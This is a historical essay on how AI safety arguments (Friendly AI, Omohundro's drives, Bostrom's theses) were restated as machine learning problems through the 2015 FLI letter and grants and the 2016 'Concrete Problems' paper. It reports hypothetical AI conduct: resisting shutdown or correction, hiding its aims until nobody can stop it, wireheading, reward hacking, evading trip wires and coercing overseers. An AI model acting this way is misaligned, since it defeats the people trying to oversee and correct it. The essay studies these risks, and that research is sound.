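# Reframing AI safety as machine learning research around 2016

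## What AI safety meant before 2015, and what machine learning researchers did

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious unintended harm. For about its first fifteen years, the people who built such systems had little involvement in the subject. A handful of writers, most of them outside university computer science departments, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity while pursuing a goal that looked harmless. Over the same years, machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data or experience, became the dominant way of building AI. Machine learning researchers rarely discussed machines far more intelligent than people.

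Around 2016, several groups tried to bring AI safety and machine learning research together. An open letter and a round of research grants came first, in 2015. In June 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out five problems that a machine learning researcher could start work on, and other groups published proposals at about the same time. It is hard to judge what these groups changed without knowing both the safety arguments they inherited and the machine learning research they hoped to bring those arguments into.

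### The older framing

The early programme was called Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer at a small non-profit then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), laid it out at near-book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition set no upper limit on how advanced those systems could be. Yudkowsky thought an AI might rewrite its own software and surpass human intelligence very quickly, and he drew two design rules from this. The first was that no safety measure may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a measure will fail in the long run. The second was that the designer should assume nobody can restrain the AI by force.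 Safety therefore depended on giving the AI the right goals.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, argued that almost any goal would cause trouble. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, whoever owns them now, because they would improve its chess. And it has a reason to protect its goal, because a change to the goal would mean less chess in future. These reasons follow from the goal of winning at chess and the ability to plan, so nobody has to program in a survival instinct.

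In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, at least in theory, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are worthwhile. A highly intelligent machine could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

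Even an agent with a modest goal may seek a large amount of resources. Bostrom imagined an agent told to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, and each further check would be worth the resources as long as the agent could do it without sacrificing anything it values.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought this material to a wide readership. The title is Bostrom's word for a system that greatly outperforms people in nearly every intellectual domain. The book added a long discussion of what happens when such a system takes its instructions literally. The philosopher John Danaher works through one of Bostrom's examples in a commentary for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. When the programmers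 forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they change the goal to "make us happy", it puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom argues that the AI may well know what the programmers meant, but this gives it no reason to change course, because its goal is to make people happy and not to do what the programmers had in mind. It might even use the knowledge to behave well until nobody could stop it. Danaher saw a serious drawback to accepting that last possibility, because if a machine could hide its aims, its good behaviour in tests would be very weak evidence of what they were.

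All of these arguments assume much the same kind of agent: one system, with one explicit goal, choosing whatever actions serve that goal best. Economists have a formula for it. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome *s*, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action *a*. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*)

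Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it will play, and it expects to play 1,000 more unless someone switches it off tonight, which has a probability of one half. Its expected utility is 500 games if it leaves the switch alone, and 995 if it spends the time of five games disabling the switch. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function includes neither the switch nor the person reaching for it.

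Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a talk from the year before, used the foundations of microeconomics to argue that a real AI would look like this formula. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money without ever improving its position. A theorem says that any agent free of such exploitable flaws behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, and Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find and remove its own flaws. Bostrom was more careful. He pointed out that an agent has little to lose by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. This concession is larger than it looks, because it leaves open whether capable systems will become single-minded maximisers or remain a collection of habits that happens to work.

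Other critics questioned whether a system with a goal would act on the world outside its task. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht, objected that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the space the algorithm searches. A chess program searches only chess positions, so it cannot consider preventing its own shutdown. This seems right about chess programs, but Omohundro's argument concerns systems that model their own hardware and the people around it, so the disagreement is about whether anyone will build such systems, and how soon. Critics also questioned the assumption that a single system would dominate. Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review of Bostrom's book, reports the economist Robin Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills,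 with no one place to improve it, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of all the others.

### Machine learning from 2012 to 2015

Most machine learning at the time was supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes a story about it from a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk. In the story, the US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 200 photographs of woodland, half of them with a tank among the trees, and use 100 of them to train a neural network. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. For each photograph, the network outputs "tank" or "no tank", and the training procedure nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.

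The measure of error is the objective function, the formal quantity that training minimises or maximises. Here it is roughly the share of photographs the network gets wrong, though in practice researchers use a smoother substitute so that small changes in the weights change its value. The 100 photographs used to adjust the weights are the training data. The researchers keep the other 100 as test data, because a network can score perfectly on its training data by memorising it, and only photographs not used in training can show whether it has learned anything general.

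In the story, the network gets a perfect score on its test, but the Army then finds it useless. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The episode may never have happened, since Yudkowsky got the story second-hand and its details vary between tellings. It is still a good illustration, because the test set came from the same batch of photographs as the training set and had the same flaw. A perfect score therefore showed only that the network would do well on more photographs from that batch.

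Neural networks were an old idea that had been unfashionable for long periods. That changed in 2012, when a "deep" network (one with many layers), later known as AlexNet, won by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. In earlier systems, engineers chose which features of an image mattered, such as edges or textures, but a deep network learns useful features from the pixels during training. Within a few years, much of the field had switched to deep learning.

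The other relevant method is reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies correct answers. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) combined this method with deep networks and applied it to Atari 2600 video games. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent received the raw pixels of the screen and the change in the score, but was not told what the objects on the screen were. Its network estimated how much reward would follow in the long run from each possible joystick movement. The agent usually made the movement with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and corrected its estimates based on the rewards it received. The method beat earlier approaches on six of the seven games tested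 and a human expert on three.

The objective in reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. On paper this agent is a close relative of Bostrom's and Omohundro's maximiser. The Atari agent itself, of course, could do nothing except move a joystick, and had no idea that it was running on a computer that someone might unplug.

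Machine learning researchers also studied what can go wrong, under headings unrelated to superintelligence. Work on risk-sensitive learning addressed systems that do well on average but occasionally fail badly. A delivery robot that saves a minute on 99 trips and falls down the stairs on the hundredth may have an excellent average, so researchers changed the objective to penalise variation or to weigh the worst outcomes more heavily. A separate literature dealt with distributional shift, the difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use, which caused the tank detector to fail. One standard remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new conditions. This works only if the training set contains such examples, so it would not have helped the tank detector, which had no training photos of tanks in sunshine.

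Safe exploration, which means learning by trial without doing anything catastrophic or irreversible, had perhaps the clearest mathematics. The usual guarantees that a reinforcement learner will explore well assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state, some course of action eventually leads to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most physical systems violate this assumption because they break before they have explored enough. A rover at the bottom of a crater, for example, cannot drive back out. Their method uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning problems, and restricts the agent to courses of action from which it can still recover. Within those limits, it favours the ones that teach the agent most. Guaranteeing that the agent can recover sacrifices some performance, but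 in experiments that included a simulated Martian landscape, the method explored better than the classical ones.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) still described safe exploration as an open problem with several competing definitions of safety. Its algorithm is for a rover that does not know beforehand which ground is dangerous. The algorithm starts from a small area known to be safe and extends it step by step, using a statistical model to estimate the risk of ground the rover has not visited.

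### Why the two hardly met

By 2015 two groups were writing about machines that do damage while pursuing the objective they were given, but they seldom read each other, partly because they published in different places. Yudkowsky's institute published *Creating Friendly AI* itself, and Omohundro spoke at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting separate from the main machine learning conferences. Before Bostrom's book, Brundage writes, the topic had appeared mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. In a draft of the chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as far as he could discern there were "no existing major works to cite". There was some contact between the groups. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included a paragraph on Friendly AI, which Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial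 intelligence* was quoting by January 2013, but it gave doctoral students nothing to work on.

The two groups differed more in their methods than in their venues. Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to work like civil engineers, who choose a design because they understand why it will bear the load. He thought early enthusiasm for neural networks was closer to alchemy, and he feared that researchers would one day build a powerful AI by piling up algorithms that worked for reasons nobody understood. Deep learning then succeeded in much that way. Its practitioners routinely tried things, kept what raised the score, and looked for explanations later, if at all.

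They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. A machine learning paper reports results on a shared task, such as those seven Atari games, and another laboratory can run the same test and try to get a better score. Bostrom and Omohundro argued from definitions, theorems and imagined cases such as the chess robot, because the systems they had in mind did not exist and could not be tested. Yudkowsky conceded that there were no statistics to consult and no confirmed model to calculate with, and concluded that this made AI catastrophes more worrying. Researchers trained on benchmarks saw the same lack of data as a good reason to work on something else, and several prominent ones said so in public. The meetings that did take place could go badly. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that his nine-year-old nephew followed the argument about the off switch without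 trouble, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face and shouted at him.

Anyone who wanted machine learning researchers to take up the older worries therefore had to restate them. A framing is a set of assumptions about what the danger is, what kind of system causes it and who should work on it. In the older framing, the danger is a catastrophe for humanity caused by a single maximiser more capable than its makers, and the work falls to a few people reasoning years ahead of the technology. For Moldovan and Abbeel, who were also writing about safety, the danger was a rover wrecked by a learner with limited abilities, and the work fell to roboticists with a simulator. A restatement could translate the older framing by putting its problems into the vocabulary of machine learning and keeping its assumptions, or escape it by giving up at least some of those assumptions,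 so that the work would still be worth doing if no superintelligence ever appeared.

It can be hard to tell whether the work of 2016 left the older framing behind or translated it into machine learning terms, and wireheading shows why. The word comes from experiments on rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and lost interest in food. Omohundro applied it to a chess robot whose utility is the number of wins stored in a register, which the robot could increase without playing chess. He thought the remedy was to define utility by what happens in the world instead. Bostrom gave a version in which the AI's goal is to "maximise the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal", and warned that the AI might seize control of the signal and then use every resource it could reach to keep it at its maximum. That goal is the reinforcement learning formula put into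 words. A researcher who writes about agents that interfere with their own reward may therefore be describing Bostrom's superintelligence under a plainer name, or a fault in ordinary learning systems that anyone with a computer can reproduce and try to repair. The equations could be the same in both cases, but the cases differ in which system the researcher means and what evidence would change the researcher's mind.

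## The 2015 open letter and the first research grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, made the first organised attempt to put the older worries to AI researchers in terms they might accept. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among those who founded it in 2014. Between January and July 2015, FLI held a conference, published an open letter with a long list of research problems, and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million for work on such problems.

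### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January in San Juan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They invited people from the two groups that had seldom read each other's work. The attendees included the three founders of DeepMind, the company behind the Atari agent; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; and Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and several economists and lawyers also came.

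The programme had one long session each on economics, on law and ethics, and on how and when anyone might create human-level AI. A three-hour session on the Sunday was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the rapid, sustained self-improvement that Yudkowsky thought possible. The session's listed questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The AI researchers who attended therefore heard the older framing from the people who had developed it.

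The conference participants could disagree about an intelligence explosion and still agree that some research was worth doing. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes a set of research priorities as the conference's result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had helped pay for the conference.

### What a signature meant

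FLI published the open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), shortly afterwards. According to FLI's *AI FAQ* (2015), its founders led the work on the letter with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, and other AI researchers contributed. The letter is four paragraphs long, and its key phrase is in the third: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

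The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" do not appear in those four paragraphs, nor does any mention of an intelligence explosion. The closest thing to a warning is a remark that research should help society enjoy AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The only benefits named are the possible end of disease and poverty.

Everyone who signed the letter agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They also agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could start on some of it at once. They did not have to believe that machines would ever match human intelligence, or that such machines might destroy humanity. By signing, they did not endorse any law or any slowing of their own work. The letter was therefore acceptable both to Yudkowsky, who signed it, and to researchers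 who thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

It is less clear how much of the attached document the signatories endorsed. In the letter, FLI presented the attachment as a source of "many examples" of useful research, so someone could sign while thinking some of the examples poor. The attachment's writers made the stronger claim that the signatures were support for the priorities it outlined, but few people who sign an open letter have studied its attachments.

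The document had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time it appeared in *AI Magazine* late that year. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning, as well as the heads of several large industrial laboratories. Bostrom and Omohundro also signed.

### The research priorities document

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) has a short-term half and a long-term half. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The short-term half begins with economics, law and ethics, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The computer science part of that half is organised around four ways a system can fail.

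Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and it answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a specification. A learning robot is much harder to verify because its designer knows only part of the environment it will work in. Learning theory typically guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system's error will be at most ε. But most such guarantees assume that each training example is drawn independently from one unchanging source, and even then a meaningful guarantee requires an impractically large number of examples. How to get high confidence in a learning agent under realistic conditions was an open problem.

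Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", so a system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false or ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and Norvig's textbook supplied an example of a bad requirement, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container must clean up as much dirt as possible. If the floor holds 50 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once collects 50 grams. A robot that repeatedly dumps the dirt and collects it again reaches 500 grams after ten rounds, but leaves the floor no cleaner. The designer should have specified a clean floor. No proof would have caught the mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

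Security is about deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and one of its problems is how to use machine learning to detect intruders in a computer network. Control is the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The example given is a self-driving car handing over to the person in it, who has to take over safely when the automation cannot cope.

None of this would have surprised an engineer, but the second half takes up the older worries under the same four headings. Russell and colleagues argued that if there is a non-negligible chance that researchers will build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, then some further research is worth paying for now. They compared it to insuring a house that will probably never burn down. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear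 chain reaction. Sceptics could fairly question the insurance comparison, because a householder knows that the policy will pay out, whereas nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would be useful for machines of an unknown design.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats systems that rewrite themselves many times as the long-term verification problem. Such a system would ideally prove that each new version is safe. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a system that relies on proofs has trouble verifying a successor that reasons in the same way. The validity problem is wireheading, in which agents "attempt to manipulate or directly control their reward signals". One suggested remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers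 a reward function from a person's behaviour instead of receiving one from a programmer. Russell had proposed this in 1998 and would later make it the basis of his own research programme. For security, the paper suggests holding an AI whose behaviour nobody trusts in a container, to protect against attacks by the AI itself.

The document's long-term control problem extends Omohundro's concern about systems that resist being switched off to include systems that resist being repurposed. It calls systems without this tendency "corrigible", a term borrowed from researchers at MIRI. At the end, it also raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion and quotes a 2008–09 AAAI panel that recorded "overall skepticism" about the idea but still wanted more research.

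Using the same headings in both halves makes the long-term problems look like harder versions of familiar ones. This is quite convincing for validity, because the vacuum cleaner and the wireheading agent both have a requirement that the designer got wrong, and only the amount of harm differs. It is less convincing for control. The difficulty with the car is that the driver may not be paying attention, and the car has no reason to resist the driver. The long-term machine does have a reason to stop people from correcting it, and better dashboards and warning sounds don't address that. This part of the document keeps Omohundro's assumption of a single-minded planner that understands its own situation, and includes it in a list of engineering problems.

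### The grants

Musk's gift of $10 million for research became public on 15 January, ten days after the conference ended. Most of it was for technical work on AI (CSER, 2015), and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. In Kumar's (2015) press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Musk explained the gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The letter does not contain the word "safety", but Musk had spent a weekend with some of the signatories and may have been relying on more than its text.

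FLI published the priorities document with its call for proposals and planned to spend about $6 million in a first round. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Reviewers shortlisted some of them, who then submitted longer proposals, and a panel made the final choice in late June. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff had read the applications and thought that good ones would otherwise go unfunded, contributed a further $1,186,000, according to its page *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). FLI announced 37 winning teams on 1 July and put the total at about $7 million, though its later account, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

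Some of the projects were ordinary computer science. One team worked on program synthesis, in which software writes a program to meet a goal the user describes, often with a few examples. Asked for a word that starts with the letter "a", such software might return just "a". This is a harmless version of the fault in Bostrom's smile-making AI, and it was worth fixing whether or not anyone ever built an AI like that. The team planned to use models from linguistics of how people work out what a speaker intends.

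The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes a project by Dietterich on "unknown unknowns", the features of the world that a system's designers never thought of. An agent can calculate expected utility only over outcomes it knows about. Dietterich proposed that the system should first rule out actions that might be unsafe, allowing for its own ignorance, and then maximise utility among those left. It would also ask people for help. The project was close to existing work on distributional shift and safe exploration.

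Owain Evans's project was closer to the long-term half of the priorities document. He wanted algorithms that learn what people value from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose optimally, so if a student put off an essay until the last night, such an algorithm might infer that she likes writing late at night. Evans planned to include procrastination and other human failings in the model, and to ask whether an AI could learn all human values this way.

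The grant furthest from practical use went to Benja Fallenstein of MIRI for simple mathematical models of corrigible agents. In her summary, she compared the work to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, was for a research centre on AI strategy and policy under Bostrom.

Most of the projects were small. FLI advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. This was a serious gap in an effort to reach machine learning researchers.

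### Vague wording or worthwhile work?

The letter may have won so many signatures because it was vague. AI researchers generally want systems to do what their owners want, so they had little reason to refuse. The wording also let people with opposite views of superintelligence sign the same text.

However, some of the same people signed a more pointed letter later in 2015, about autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers as signatories, including LeCun, Norvig and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. But a weapon that picks its own targets is a much more familiar danger than a machine that resists being switched off, and nobody asked them to sign a letter about the second. Even the mild approach drew criticism, as Russell and colleagues noted that people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously"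 contested.

The applications are better evidence than the signatures that researchers thought the work worthwhile, because a proposal takes weeks to write. The short-term half of the priorities document cites existing research on nearly every topic, so people in those areas could see how their work fit in. But the grants also offered money, and because the document listed work that researchers already valued, they could easily apply with projects they would have pursued anyway.

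Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports the organisation's growing concern about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety but in practice continue the researchers' other work. It does not name any such projects or say how many there were. Its assessment of the programme relied heavily on Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document, helped to run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy, so he had little reason to be harsh. Of the 37 projects, he picked out four as especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy considered nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, though nobody had studied them in depth. Grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers by then, but this count does not distinguish new work from old work under a new label.

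The vague wording probably explains most of the signatures, and the familiar problems in the short-term half explain many of the applications. Neither the signatures nor the applications are much evidence that mainstream researchers had accepted the long-term half. But the mild letter reached places that Bostrom's arguments had not. According to Open Philanthropy, the letter was partly why an official at the National Science Foundation, a main public funder of American computer science, contacted Russell, who then pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

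## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper of June 2016

In June 2016, a year after the Future of Life Institute chose its first grantees, six machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper described five safety problems that others in their field could start on, reviewed earlier work on them and suggested experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a research laboratory that had opened six months earlier. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's share of the work. The authors thanked Shane Legg of DeepMind and Peter Norvig for detailed comments, and had also talked to people from the older AI safety community, including Daniel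 Dewey and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI.

### Accidents and their origins

The paper is about accidents, by which the authors meant unintended harmful behaviour caused by the bad design of an AI system in real use. In an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system does harm the designer did not expect. A burglar who uses AI to choose houses does not cause an accident in this sense, nor does a company that sells a product it knows to be harmful. Amodei and colleagues supported research on privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, but treated these as separate subjects.

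"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective function, so that the system does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Negative side effects and reward hacking both start this way. In other cases the designer knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person to judge the result, but checking often is impractical. The system has to extrapolate from a few judgements and may do it badly. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising such a system well. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern systems that have the right objective and would behave well with an accurate model of the world, but that learn from too little data or from data unlike the conditions they meet.

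The remedy for an accident depends on its cause. More training will help a robot that misjudges an unfamiliar room, but it may make a robot with a wrong objective more dangerous, since the robot gets better at pursuing that objective.

Amodei and colleagues also explained why researchers had paid some of these problems so little attention. Side effects are rare in a simple environment, and an agent has to be fairly sophisticated to cheat its reward function in a dangerous way. A speech recogniser only produces text, which a person can ignore or correct, whereas a system that controls an industrial process may do damage before anyone can step in. Reinforcement learning, complex environments and autonomous systems were all becoming more common, so the authors expected accidents to become a bigger problem. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

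### Negative side effects

Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. To put illustrative numbers on it, say that delivering the box earns a reward of 10 and each step costs 1. The path through the vase takes 4 steps and the path around it takes 6:

through the vase: 10 − 4 = 6

around the vase: 10 − 6 = 4

The robot breaks the vase because its reward function does not mention the vase. This amounts to valuing the vase at zero, so even a tiny saving of time is worth the breakage. If the designer adds a penalty *c* for breaking it, the short path earns 6 − *c*, and the robot goes around only if *c* is more than 2. The designer therefore has to think of the vase in advance and know roughly how much the shortcut is worth. An office contains many things a robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all with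 a suitable penalty for each.

Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general remedy. One candidate is an impact regulariser, an extra term in the objective that penalises change to the environment. In its simplest form, the penalty grows with the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. Suppose the robot loses 3 for every object, apart from the box, that has changed since the start. Breaking the vase now leaves it with 3, so it goes around and earns 4.

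But suppose a colleague comes in to take away a chair. The missing chair would reduce the robot's total by 3, leaving it with 1. If the robot can keep the colleague out by taking 2 extra steps to block the doorway, it finishes with 2, so it blocks the doorway. The penalty depends only on what has changed, not who changed it, so a robot with this objective resists changes made by other people or by nature as strongly as it avoids making its own.

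A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had followed a passive policy, written π_null, such as standing still. The colleague would have taken the chair anyway, so the robot is not penalized for its absence. The robot is now penalized for blocking the doorway, because that leaves a chair in the room that would otherwise be gone. The vase would have survived if the robot had stood still, so breaking it still carries a penalty of 3.

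It is hard to define what counts as passive. A robot holding a heavy box may drop it on someone's foot if it suddenly stops acting. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting from a policy known to be safe, though not very good, and improving on it, but someone then has to supply a safe policy for each setting. Measuring distance is also difficult because the result depends on how the robot describes the room. A spinning fan is unchanging if the description records only that the fan is on, but it changes constantly if the description includes the position of the blades.

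Another proposal was to learn the regulariser from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a designer could train the part of the objective that deals with side effects separately and reuse it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising an agent for being in a position to do damage, even if it does none. It discussed a measure called empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that one quantity reveals about another. An agent locked in a room has little empowerment, and getting a key would increase it.

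Amodei and colleagues themselves found serious faults in penalising empowerment. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment. An agent has the maximum if somebody nearby writes down everything it does, even though the effect on the world is trivial. A penalty on empowerment might even lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. The paper mentioned several other approaches, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the basis of the Berkeley programme, but did not claim that any of them was ready to use.

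"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a small experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a simulated room full of vases, with a reward that does not mention the vases. The vases are in new random places each time, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. If a regulariser kept the vases intact, researchers could try it in real environments, and eventually on completely different tasks.

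### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent finds a way to score well that the designer did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. One that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes, like the vacuum cleaner in the 2015 priorities document. This had already happened outside reinforcement learning. When researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

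Amodei and colleagues argued that these cases have general causes that researchers could study, and are not just mistakes by individual designers. The robot can observe only whether the office looks clean from where it is, so designers often have to reward appearances. A complicated system is likely to contain loopholes for the same reason that a long program is likely to contain bugs. A reward that depends on an abstract idea may need a neural network to recognise that idea, and people can fool neural networks with carefully altered inputs.

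Some measures are good guides only until a system optimises them. If offices that use more bleach are usually cleaner, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, and the robot might pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In a related case, an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, which brings them more clicks and therefore even larger type. An advertisement that was briefly popular can then dominate permanently.

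The remaining cause is that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even the most abstract reward, which makes wireheading possible. The authors were especially worried about systems in which a person supplies the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

The evidence for these causes was uneven in 2016. Game-playing agents already exploited bugs, and advertising systems already had feedback loops, but no learning system could threaten its supervisor for a better score. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" conceded that engineers could usually catch and repair the faults in simple systems without much loss, but predicted that the faults would get worse as agents became more capable and acted over longer periods.

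"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed ten possible defences against agents that exploit weaknesses in their reward functions, though its authors did not expect any one of them to be enough. Normally the reward function stays the same while the agent searches it for weaknesses. One defence was to add a second learning system, which could search for situations that the agent rates highly and a person rates poorly, and correct the reward accordingly. That system would have to be more powerful than the agent, in a "somewhat subtle" sense.

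Another defence, model lookahead, applies to agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. It rewards the agent based on the future it is planning, so a plan to replace the reward function can receive a low score from the existing function, which would have no effect once replaced. A simpler defence is to cap total reward, which removes the incentive to pursue unlikely schemes with enormous rewards. A cap doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes, because the robot does that to get only the normal maximum reward.

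Designers could also deliberately plant a weakness and stop any agent that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues called this a trip wire, and added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways. A cleaning robot that did this would closely resemble the machine Bostrom described, which behaves well until nobody can stop it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment with a more realistic version of the "delusion box", a device through which an agent can alter its own perceptions. In a detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent might be able to bend the light around it so that a dirty room looks clean. Researchers would try to train an agent that cleans the room anyway.

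### Scalable oversight

A designer may want the robot to clean in the way that would most please the user after a few hours of careful inspection. But if each inspection takes two hours, 1,000 rounds of training would require 2,000 hours of inspection, so the designer will use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. These signals fail in some of the cases that matter most, which makes side effects and reward hacking more likely.

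The robot's treatment of lost property raises the same problem. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep phones, and it can't ask about every object. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of a podcast recorded that summer, Amodei gave the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

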